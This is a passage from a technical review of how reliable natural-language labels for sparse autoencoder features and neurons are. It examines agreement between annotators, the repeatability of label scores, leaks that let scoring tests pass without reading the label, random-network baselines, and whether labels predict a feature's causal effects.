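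To compare the groupings, the researchers matched each annotator's groups with another's so that the matched groups shared as many maps as possible.

| What counts as agreement between two annotators | Average |
|---|---|
| Both named the map, out of the maps that either named | 0.79 |
| The map falls in matching groups, with each group matched to one other | 0.78 |
| The map falls in matching groups, with one group allowed to match several | 0.91 |
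| Groups matched one to one have names with the same meaning | 0.57 |
| Their names have the same meaning, or one includes the other | 0.98 |

Much of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the bird. One annotator's "open wing" and "body" both corresponded to another's "wing". Matched names had the same meaning 98 percent of the time for the red-winged blackbird but only 37 percent for the green jay. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues concluded that names should not be trusted to mean exactly the same thing across annotators, although inclusion relations between names were more reliable.

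The higher figures in the table are easy to reach. None is corrected for chance, and when one group may match several, an annotator who put every map into a single group would score a perfect 1. "Wing" and "wing and eye" count as compatible because one includes the other. The annotators also named individual maps without knowing which unit each came from, and a unit's most common name covered only about half of its named maps. The study is good evidence about how people divide up what they see in the maps, but weaker evidence about whether they would give a whole unit the same label.

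The closest comparison of freely worded labels for SAE features uses language models as labelers. In the experiment by van der Ben and colleagues, changing the labeler altered the labels only slightly more than giving the same labeler a new sample of examples. Much of the apparent difference between labelers may therefore be ordinary variation between attempts.

### Choosing from a list

When labelers choose from a fixed list of categories, differences in wording no longer matter, but agreement still depends on how fine the categories are. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) generated images from the averaged activations of a network that classifies tissue samples, and asked four pathologists which tissue or cancer each image showed. For nine types of tissue, their agreement was 0.58 on Fleiss' kappa, a version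 of kappa for more than two raters.

For a set of five cancers, kappa was 0.59, and it rose to 0.82 when the researchers merged the adenocarcinomas, which are cancers of gland tissue. For a set of eleven cancers, merging them raised kappa from 0.11 to 0.37. The pathologists used the same list and had similar training, but they barely agreed on the finest categories. They also agreed less about real tissue when the categories were similar, so Gustav and colleagues attribute much of the ambiguity to the diseases themselves.

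### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues tested whether experts agree about SAE features. They built DECODE, a program for diagnosing faults in machine-written labels, and asked three interpretability researchers to use it on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the program could show examples that activated the feature at four levels of strength, as well as labels by Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini. It also showed phrases on which the labels agreed, and their scores.

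The experts wrote no labels. They sorted features into five categories in three steps:

1. They compared pairs of features with similar directions and marked those that divided a concept without a clear boundary, such as the "sta" and "state" pair ("incoherent splitting").
2. They decided which of the remaining features had labels that matched the pattern in their examples ("well explained").
3. For the rest, they decided what had gone wrong. The labels might omit a shared spelling or word form ("missed syntax") or a shared topic or tone ("missed context"), or the examples might have no coherent pattern at all ("noisy activation").

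Kappa ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, which researchers usually call moderate to substantial agreement. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated "well explained" from "noisy activation", that is, in how many odd examples they allowed before deciding that a label no longer described a feature. This disagreement was systematic, as we would expect from labeler bias, but it was about the experts' standards, not their vocabulary.

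These kappas probably rest on very few features. In about two hours each, the three experts put only 88, 85 and 106 features into a final category by hand. The totals that Kim and colleagues report imply that any two experts had only 16 to 25 of these features in common, so a single changed answer could move kappa by up to about 0.1. The program also picked many of the features for their ambiguity, so agreement on ordinary features could be higher.

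Software assigned the other 99 percent of the final categories, mostly through a classifier trained on each expert's own answers. The first number in each cell below is how many features the expert judged by hand, and the second is the total after the software finished.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |
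| Missed syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |

The experts' totals for the two largest categories are similar, but they may cover different features. For rare categories, the software greatly magnified small differences between experts. It assigned 70 features to "missed syntax" based on three hand judgments by one expert, and 1,187 based on six by another.

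To check quality, one of the paper's authors, with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8, prepared reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category, then averages the results with equal weight for rare and common categories. A perfect score is 1. The experts' hand judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's answers, on features that other experts had judged by hand, scored 0.23 to 0.29.

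The reference set contained many difficult features, so the classifier may do better on the rest of the dictionary, but nobody has checked. Kim and colleagues consider the finer diagnoses of individual features unreliable. Citing the kappas as agreement about 16,384 features would therefore be wrong.

### Reading the machine's label first

The second expert usually read the phrases common to the machine-written labels before looking at the examples. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. In the third step, the expert noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to "well explained". The same thing happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that a first suggestion influences how a person reads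 later evidence.

The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples first and had no such reversals, but one of them turned to the machine's phrases when stuck. This expert couldn't form an idea from the examples for feature 582, so they tried the phrase "careful examination of records", then rejected it after rereading the examples and finding several mismatches.

Three reversals by one person are only observational evidence, since nobody randomized the reading order. The procedure could also reveal the effect in only one direction, because the expert looked again, in a third step, only at features whose labels were rejected in the second. If reading the label first had led the expert to accept a bad one, the procedure would not have caught the mistake.

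Kim and colleagues recommend that programs make people examine the evidence before they see the labels. DECODE's first step instead displays a machine-written label above each feature's examples. The language model may also have influenced the reference answers, because their author judged each feature independently but then consulted the model's reasons before settling on an answer.

### Approving a finished label

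Agreement is often highest when people only have to say whether a label fits. O'Mahony and colleagues showed eight people four sets of images, each with a label, and the participants accepted the labels 97 percent of the time. The one objection in 32 answers came from a domain expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". A participant who approved everything would have had an acceptance rate at least as high, so the figure doesn't show whether these people would have rejected a bad label.

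*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports a much larger study of the same kind. Three crowd workers per neuron rated descriptions on a five-point scale, for up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of two image networks. On average they agreed with the descriptions, but an average rating can be high even if the raters disagree about which labels are bad.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, offer a better test, because they deliberately included features whose descriptions had scored badly. Two researchers independently judged whether the description of each of 40 SAE features was plausible. They agreed on 37 (92.5 percent), with a kappa of 0.826. Given their mix of answers, chance would have produced agreement on only about 57 percent. When the same two people sorted the same 40 features by how input and output descriptions relate, kappa was 0.576. Since the people and features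 were the same, the difference must come from the task.

People may also approve a label that they would not have written themselves. Seven people accepted "curvy", but they might have written seven different words for those images. The approval rate is the relevant figure for someone checking a directory, but someone searching it by keyword depends more on whether other people would have chosen the same words.

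### Why agreement does not make a label correct

Labelers can all agree and still be wrong, because they may all see the same incomplete evidence. Careful people would all label the feature that misses "short" as "starts with S", because its examples don't show the exception. People who read the sentences that most strongly activate a BERT feature in a single dataset could likewise agree on a theme that doesn't hold in another dataset.

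Labelers may also share a blind spot. One of the DECODE experts said that surface patterns, such as spelling, were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. If that is true of most people, everyone on a panel could give a topic label to a feature that responds to a word ending. Kim and colleagues use agreement between three language models as a sign of reliability, but warn that this too may reflect shared biases, so they also test each label against text that activates the feature and text that doesn't.

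Agreement between labelers is still somewhat informative. Where two or three experts had judged the same feature by hand, taking the majority answer changed 21 of the experts' final categories, for a net gain of nine matches with the reference answers. This modestly supports pooling judgments, though the reference answers are one person's reading of the categories.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. "Wing" and "open wing" may both be accurate at different levels of detail, whereas "brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" imply that different images will activate the unit. Showing the network a picture of a pole would settle which of those last two labels is right, but asking more people to vote would not.

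## Do the scores given to labels show that the labels are right?

Automated scoring checks a label against the network itself, which a panel of people cannot do. But like any measurement, the score can be unreliable, meaning that a repeat gives a different result, or invalid, meaning that it measures something other than what people think it does. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too much is reliable but wrong.

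### Scoring the same feature twice

To test reliability, van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly and calculated the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ measures how much features differ from one another, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ measures how much a single feature's score varies from one scoring to the next. An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score each time. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's last score doesn't help predict its next one. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one under 0.5 is poor.

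Suppose we score four features and then score them again, once with a steady test and once with an unsteady one.

| Feature | First scoring | Second scoring, steady test | Second scoring, unsteady test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ICC with the first scoring | | 0.96 | 0.14 |

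The averages are identical, so anyone who looked only at averages would miss the difference between the tests.

Van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 features per experiment, from Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. They scored the labels with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, always using Gemini Flash as the judge. Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that fit its label. They changed the same four things as in their comparison of labels, one at a time. Each draw took ten examples at random from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly.

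| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Labeler | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
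| Wording of the label | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Detection holds up well when a different model writes the label, and both detection and simulation hold up when only the wording changes. But the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, which may inflate these results. Fuzzing does poorly in every row. Even a paraphrase changes which features score well on it, so van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

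The worst figures for simulation and purity come from drawing new examples, which should make no difference. Each draw also produced a new label, but the scores changed even though the labels were similar in meaning. This is probably partly because the tests are short. For detection, the judge saw ten activating snippets and ten others. If a label deserves a score of 75 percent, chance alone can put its result anywhere between about 56 and 94 percent on a test of 20 questions. That range is wider than the one covering the middle half of features in the dictionary scored by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, so chance could easily outweigh the real differences. A longer test would help but cost more to run.

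A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret because, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, the change in score may reflect a property of the feature. A feature that responds to programming terms may score well on computer code and badly on Wikipedia because it is specific to code. But this cannot easily explain the results for the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one overlapped less with the ten best on the other than two random lists would have.

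Redrawing the examples had a similar effect. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten features from one draw and the top ten from another had about as much overlap as two random lists would, or less. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. Anyone who picks out the best-scoring features for closer study would probably get different ones on a second run.

Average scores are much steadier. The average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found the same steadiness in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Five runs on one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, each with a different random seed, gave an average label score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin estimates that a difference of 0.016 between two such averages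 is unlikely to be noise from the test. The test is precise enough to separate good dictionaries from bad ones, but when Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, label scores varied more between training runs than between variants.

Chanin also notes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the features would pass any test of reliability. Chanin checked the validity of several other SAEBench scores by comparing them with the truth in an artificial network whose features were known in advance. This check doesn't work for label scores, because the artificial features have no meaning that anyone could put into words, so the evidence on the validity of label scores is indirect.

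### Passing the test without reading the label

A score can be evidence about a label only if the judge can't do well without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small.

The software that prepared the snippets marked tokens in a way that usually revealed whether a snippet was activating. It cut each activating snippet to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the ninth token was the strongest in 91 percent of them and was nearly always marked for the judge. In the non-activating snippets, it marked fixed positions that almost never included the ninth token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and the text and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels and 0.5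 for chance.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code, partly by guessing. A second rule avoids the guesswork by using only the number of marks, which was higher in the non-activating snippets. This rule scored 0.969.

The judges may not have used these clues. Each had 16 snippets on which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, and they got nearly all of them right. But that is too few snippets to be sure, and the judges did somewhat better on features where counting marks works well. Chen did not find that the clues change which features score best. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is unimpressive on these snippets, because a program can score higher by applying these rules without understanding the text.

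Chen found problems in other data too. The test files that OpenAI released with its simulation scores list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting activity on those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227. GPT-4 with the labels reached 0.160, although it was not shown the order. In the current version of delphi, the open-source program for the pipeline of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, the labeler was also shown 10 of the 50 test snippets for every feature.

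A cleaner test showed that the labels do contain real information about when features fire. Chen cut new snippets at random points in ordinary web text, which removes the clue about position, and had a commercial model called Jev predict each token's activation for 49 features. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right labels and at 0.013 with the labels shuffled among features. A correlation of 0.331 is modest, and Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's snippets, which also differ in length and in how many are activating.

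Shuffling the labels is a cheap control that any study could run, and it is more informative than comparing a score with 0.5.

### Do machine judges answer as people would?

Labels are for human readers, so it also matters whether a person would have made the same predictions as the language model. Jin and colleagues asked three people to read activating examples for each of 30 features, write a description, and predict which of 15 new snippets would activate the feature. They compared these predictions with those of GPT-5-mini, which worked from a machine-written label. On average, a person's answers matched the model's 97.3 percent of the time. The correlation between their scores averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the person.

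Both figures can be true because one counts answers and the other compares features. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so each disagreement changes the gap between their scores by one answer in 15. The less the features differ in score, the larger that change is by comparison. In this study, average scores were above 0.9 for most of the SAE designs, so a typical feature would have had only one or two wrong answers.

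Here is a made-up set of results of the same size, with 30 features and 15 snippets for each feature. The cells give the number of features.

| | Person makes no mistakes | Person makes 1 | Person makes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes no mistakes | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Model makes 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Model makes 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

For 18 of the features, the person and the model make equally many mistakes, and we can assume that they make the same ones. For the other 12, they differ on a single snippet. They therefore disagree on 12 of 450 answers, a match of 97.3 percent. The correlation between their scores is only 0.73 because every feature has between zero and two mistakes, so a single answer makes a large difference.

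So a machine judge can replace a person for estimating how well a whole dictionary's labels work, but it is a weaker substitute for deciding which of two good labels is better. Scores from the larger GPT-5 correlated with GPT-5-mini's at between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the SAE, so the two related models agreed with each other more closely than GPT-5-mini agreed with most of the people.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

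Researchers often take a high score as a sign not only that the label is right, but also that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They also used the models as they were before training. For each SAE, they had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features and scored the labels by fuzzing.

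In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so the same word looked different every time. Scores then fell to nearly chance, so the overlap was not due to the scoring method giving everything a high mark.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. An untrained network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time it appears. Most words are rare, and sparse autoencoders are built to find this kind of pattern, so one can learn a feature for a particular word, and a labeler can name that word correctly. Heap and colleagues show with small artificial examples that random layers can preserve this sparse structure and perhaps sharpen it, but they leave open which effect matters more in a language model.

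The features themselves did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract than a word. In the random models, they mostly responded to one token or a few. The label scores did not reflect this difference, because a label like "the word 'however'" is as easy to test as a label about irony, and probably easier.

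Some results do show a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores clearly separated the two, but their network had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Another group found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language is a special case because its concepts tend to be rare, which makes them easy for an SAE to isolate even in raw text, while a useful idea in chess may come up all the time.

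None of this makes the labels wrong, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained networks. Given their result, a good score supports a claim about when a feature fires but leaves open whether training put it there. It also leaves open whether other features deserve the same label and whether changing the feature would have the effect the label suggests.

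### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while preventing some parts from learning. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each SAE and judged the labels on 100 snippets per feature. For one SAE design, the labels scored 0.88 on average in the restricted version and 0.90 in the fully trained version.

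These features were only partly random, so their scores don't show that random features get labels as good as real ones. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that would be useful for the SAE to learn. That is far above the similarity of two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B, which is typically about 0.02. Training could also freely change the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a label's score depends entirely on when the feature fires.

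A stricter version supports this reading. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values and trained just the firing thresholds and the decoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. So label scores do drop when the firing pattern is largely random. Thirty percent is still surprisingly high for features that nobody trained to respond to anything in particular, and some had labels as abstract as words for kindness and positive traits.

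Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data casts more doubt on the features than on the labels. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four SAE designs on them. Three of the four found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, even though the reconstructions accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data. An SAE can evidently reconstruct data well using the wrong features. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of how SAEs are evaluated, not a verdict against SAEs, and suggest that any new design should beat the partly random versions by a clear margin.

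### Taking the label out of the test

A low score may be due to a bad label, a weak judge, or a feature that responds to nothing anyone could describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, try to separate the third cause from the other two by evaluating features without labels. They also question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a short phrase. In their view, it is enough that a person can look at some examples and tell which new ones belong with them.

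In their main test, the judge sees five snippets, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. The four activating snippets all have similar activation strengths, so the test can show whether a feature is as easy to recognize when it fires weakly as when it fires strongly.

Paulo and Belrose did the puzzle themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent when the activations were strongest. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven below 30 percent. Most of these features were therefore recognizable to some degree without anyone naming them.

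Language models' results on the puzzle were similar to people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84, and the two human judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 features. The models were generally worse than the people at recognizing the features. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests that the models were not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see. But the only people tested were the researchers who designed the puzzle, and the comparison between them used only three to five puzzles per feature.

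The puzzle also gives some evidence about weak activations, which labelers often ignore. Accuracy was up to 20 percent lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance, so weak activations are not merely noise. In a variant, all five snippets activated the feature, but four were among the strongest examples and one was weak. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. This suggests that for many features the weak examples look different from the strong ones, so a label written from the strong examples may not describe the weak ones.

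A faster method uses no judge. A small model turns each snippet into a list of numbers representing its content, and the score depends on whether snippets that activate the feature resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. These scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48, probably because the small model compares whole snippets and gives little weight to the particular token that activates the feature.

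A test without labels does not solve the problem that Heap and colleagues raised, since judges would very easily find the intruder for a feature that fires on a single word in an untrained network. The test also cannot show that any label is right. It is most useful alongside a label score for the same feature. If judges can find the intruder but the label scores badly, the label needs rewriting. If they cannot find the intruder either, better wording is unlikely to help.

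## What do labels leave out about the features they name?

A label's score depends only on when the feature fires, but readers usually take the label to mean more. Someone who finds a feature labeled "deception" will probably expect it to respond to every kind of deception and to have something to do with whether the model deceives.

These two expectations match a definition from philosophy. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

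1. The part activates when the input contains instances of the concept.
2. Removing or changing the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot solve ordinary addition problems without it. Real models usually meet these conditions only approximately, and Freiesleben doubted that single units meet them at all. Network Dissection had linked as many as 37 units in one image classifier to "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units reduced accuracy on a class by only about 8 percent on average.

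Ronge and colleagues apply the same conditions to SAE features. The conditions can also be used to test labels, because a label names the concept a feature supposedly represents. A feature may meet the conditions for one label but not for another.

### What the strongest examples hide

A feature that fires on one token in a thousand will fire 10,000 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens. A labeler who reads the 20 strongest examples sees 0.2 percent of these, all from the top of its activation range. If the feature responds strongly to one thing and half as strongly to another, all 20 examples will show the first thing, even if the second accounts for most of the firings. The label will still score well if the judge's test snippets also come from the strongest examples. *Activation Pattern SVD*, which proposes a different way to interpret features, makes the general statistical point that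 the most extreme examples may be anomalies.

Small activations often don't seem interpretable, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe, so a label is at fault only if the examples it leaves out have a recognizable pattern of their own. Ronge and colleagues found several such patterns by hand. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public collection of dictionaries with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels. For each feature they examined, the researchers wrote short texts that either fitted the label or only resembled something that did, and recorded where the feature fired. They also steered the model by raising or lowering the feature's strength while the model was writing, and read the result.

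Some labels passed both parts of this check. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the token "coff", which begins both words. The researchers had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. It normally wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used words such as "casket". The feature therefore meets both conditions fairly well for the letters "coff", but not for the drink. Coffee is probably much more common than coffins in web text, which would explain how the labeler missed the pattern.

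Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature supposedly about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fired on camera exposure, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a text about photography. A feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. A feature labeled as mentions of climate change fired on almost 97 percent of tokens, so its label can describe only a small part of what it does.

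Ronge and colleagues present these as examples, not a representative sample, so the examples don't show how common bad labels are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern if people want to use features in safety-critical settings. That argument is reasonable for someone who plans to rely on a label without checking it, but it is a weaker objection to labels in general, since several of these labels would be easy to correct.

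A small experiment posted on an internet forum shows that a label can fit only a few of a feature's strongest examples. Its author took 40 random features from a large dictionary for Gemma 3 27B, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each one from its five strongest examples, and tested the labels on the next ten. One label described parts of the word "Redbubble", and common function words, in instructions for using Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods. The three strongest examples mentioned Redbubble, but the fourth looked like a page of questions and answers from a honey shop, the seventh was a note about a software bug fix, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

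Even the eighth example is among the feature's strongest, so the label failed well before the weak end of the range. But the author picked this feature because two labeling methods had described it very differently, so this case is probably worse than average. The feature may also respond to nothing anyone could describe. Across all 40 features, detection scores were close to chance, far below the median of 0.74 in the much larger study by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues. The author suspected that either the labels or the tests were broken. The experiment illustrates the risk of using five examples, but it is poor evidence of how often such labels fail.

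### Early tests on neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both conditions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test. For each label, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fitted it, and they searched a corpus for other text on which the neuron fired.

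On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the test cases that fitted its label, and the label covered 50 percent of the cases on which the neuron fired. The neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", which makes it hard to say what would count as an error.

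The original scores were high because each came from just ten passages, five of them the neuron's strongest and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the probability that at least one of the five random passages contains it is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

The label would therefore get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200, even though the neuron does not respond to one of the two years in the label. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would expose the mistake.

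For the second condition, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between sentences. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from the same sentence about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers chose neurons by their labels and ran these tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Only the neurons with number labels had a larger effect.

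When the researchers instead chose neurons by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words, those neurons had much larger effects. So the activations contained information about which neurons mattered that the labels had lost. The researchers also found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer, probably because the computation is spread across neurons. These results are a poor guide to how well labels for SAE features perform today, but they show that a label can score highly without helping to predict what happens when somebody changes the unit.

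### Describing a feature by what it does

A label can also come from a feature's effects. One method strengthens the feature and records which next tokens become more likely. Another, which needs no input text, multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every possible next token. In both cases, a language model then writes a label from the top-ranked tokens.

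*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compared labels written from output tokens with the usual kind, written from activating examples. In the output test, the model wrote three sets of texts, one with the labeled feature strengthened and two with other features strengthened. A judge given only the label had to pick the set that matched it. Labels written from activating examples usually did worse on this test than labels written from output tokens, but better on a test of when the feature fires. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best, but even with these the judge picked the right set at most about two thirds of the time, compared with one third for guessing.

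Some features make sense only in light of both what activates them and what they promote. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Together, these descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect something in the text, from output features, which mainly make the model more likely to produce certain words. They sampled 100 features per layer in two Gemma 2 models and found few that did both clearly. Input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", but strengthening it had no useful effect before the model's output degenerated into repeating "school". A feature in layer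 22 promotes the word "hair" without firing on hair words, and strengthening it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

This distinction matters to anyone who uses labels to choose features for steering. When Arad and colleagues discarded features that had little effect on the expected words, steering scores were two to three times as high as those previously published for SAEs. But the best score in one layer was 0.546, while asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075.

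Liu and colleagues compared input and output descriptions for 215 features of Gemma 2 2B, all of which had passed tests on both sides:

| Relation between input and output | Share of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Fires on construction materials, promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Fires on tourism, promotes "Malibu" and "Puglia" |
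| No established connection | 7.0% | Fires on "progress", promotes British forms such as "whilst" |

It would be too strict to say that about 70 percent of input labels fail the second condition. A language model predicts what comes next, so a feature that detects tourism would be of little use if it only promoted the word "tourism". Freiesleben's condition requires that changing the feature change the concept's role in the output, and a feature that responds to talk of tourism by promoting the names of destinations may well meet it. The 7 percent without a connection are the clearest failures. For the middle group, the input label may be correct, but it leaves out the feature's effect on the output.

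The exact shares are also uncertain because the researchers used a language model to help sort the features and had to judge when two concepts counted as the same. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* reports a manual comparison of 100 features, in which 41 percent had similar input and output descriptions.

Output tokens don't reveal every feature's role either. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used only the weights to find features that promote a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified, though this share depends on cutoffs the researchers chose. The selected features did have the predicted effects. In at least 88 percent of comparisons, removing one changed the score of its top word more than removing a similar feature that had not qualified. Some of the other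 features may affect which earlier words the next layer attends to. Such a feature could matter a great deal to the computation without having recognizable words in either its input or its output.

### Why activations cannot settle the matter

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that it is impossible in general to infer a feature's effects from its activations without further assumptions about the network, so a better labeler with more examples would not generally be enough.

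The idea behind the proof is simple. Suppose a model's output depends on two internal quantities, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ happens to be zero in every recorded text. The recordings then fit both of these rules equally well:

$$F = 2x \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = 2x + 5y$$

If a researcher adds 1 to $y$, the output stays the same under the first rule and rises by 5 under the second. Nobody can work out from the recordings which will happen. Whenever an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally, the recordings determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect. A label written from activating examples is based on the same recordings.

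Anyone who has the model can easily get the missing information. A single backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues used this to predict whether removing a feature would make an answer more or less likely, and were right in 91 to 97 percent of cases where the removal had any effect. Predictions from a statistical fit to the activations were right in only 17 to 35 percent. That is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, perhaps partly because the fit used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

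The researchers illustrate the difference with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it shows only that this can happen.

### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

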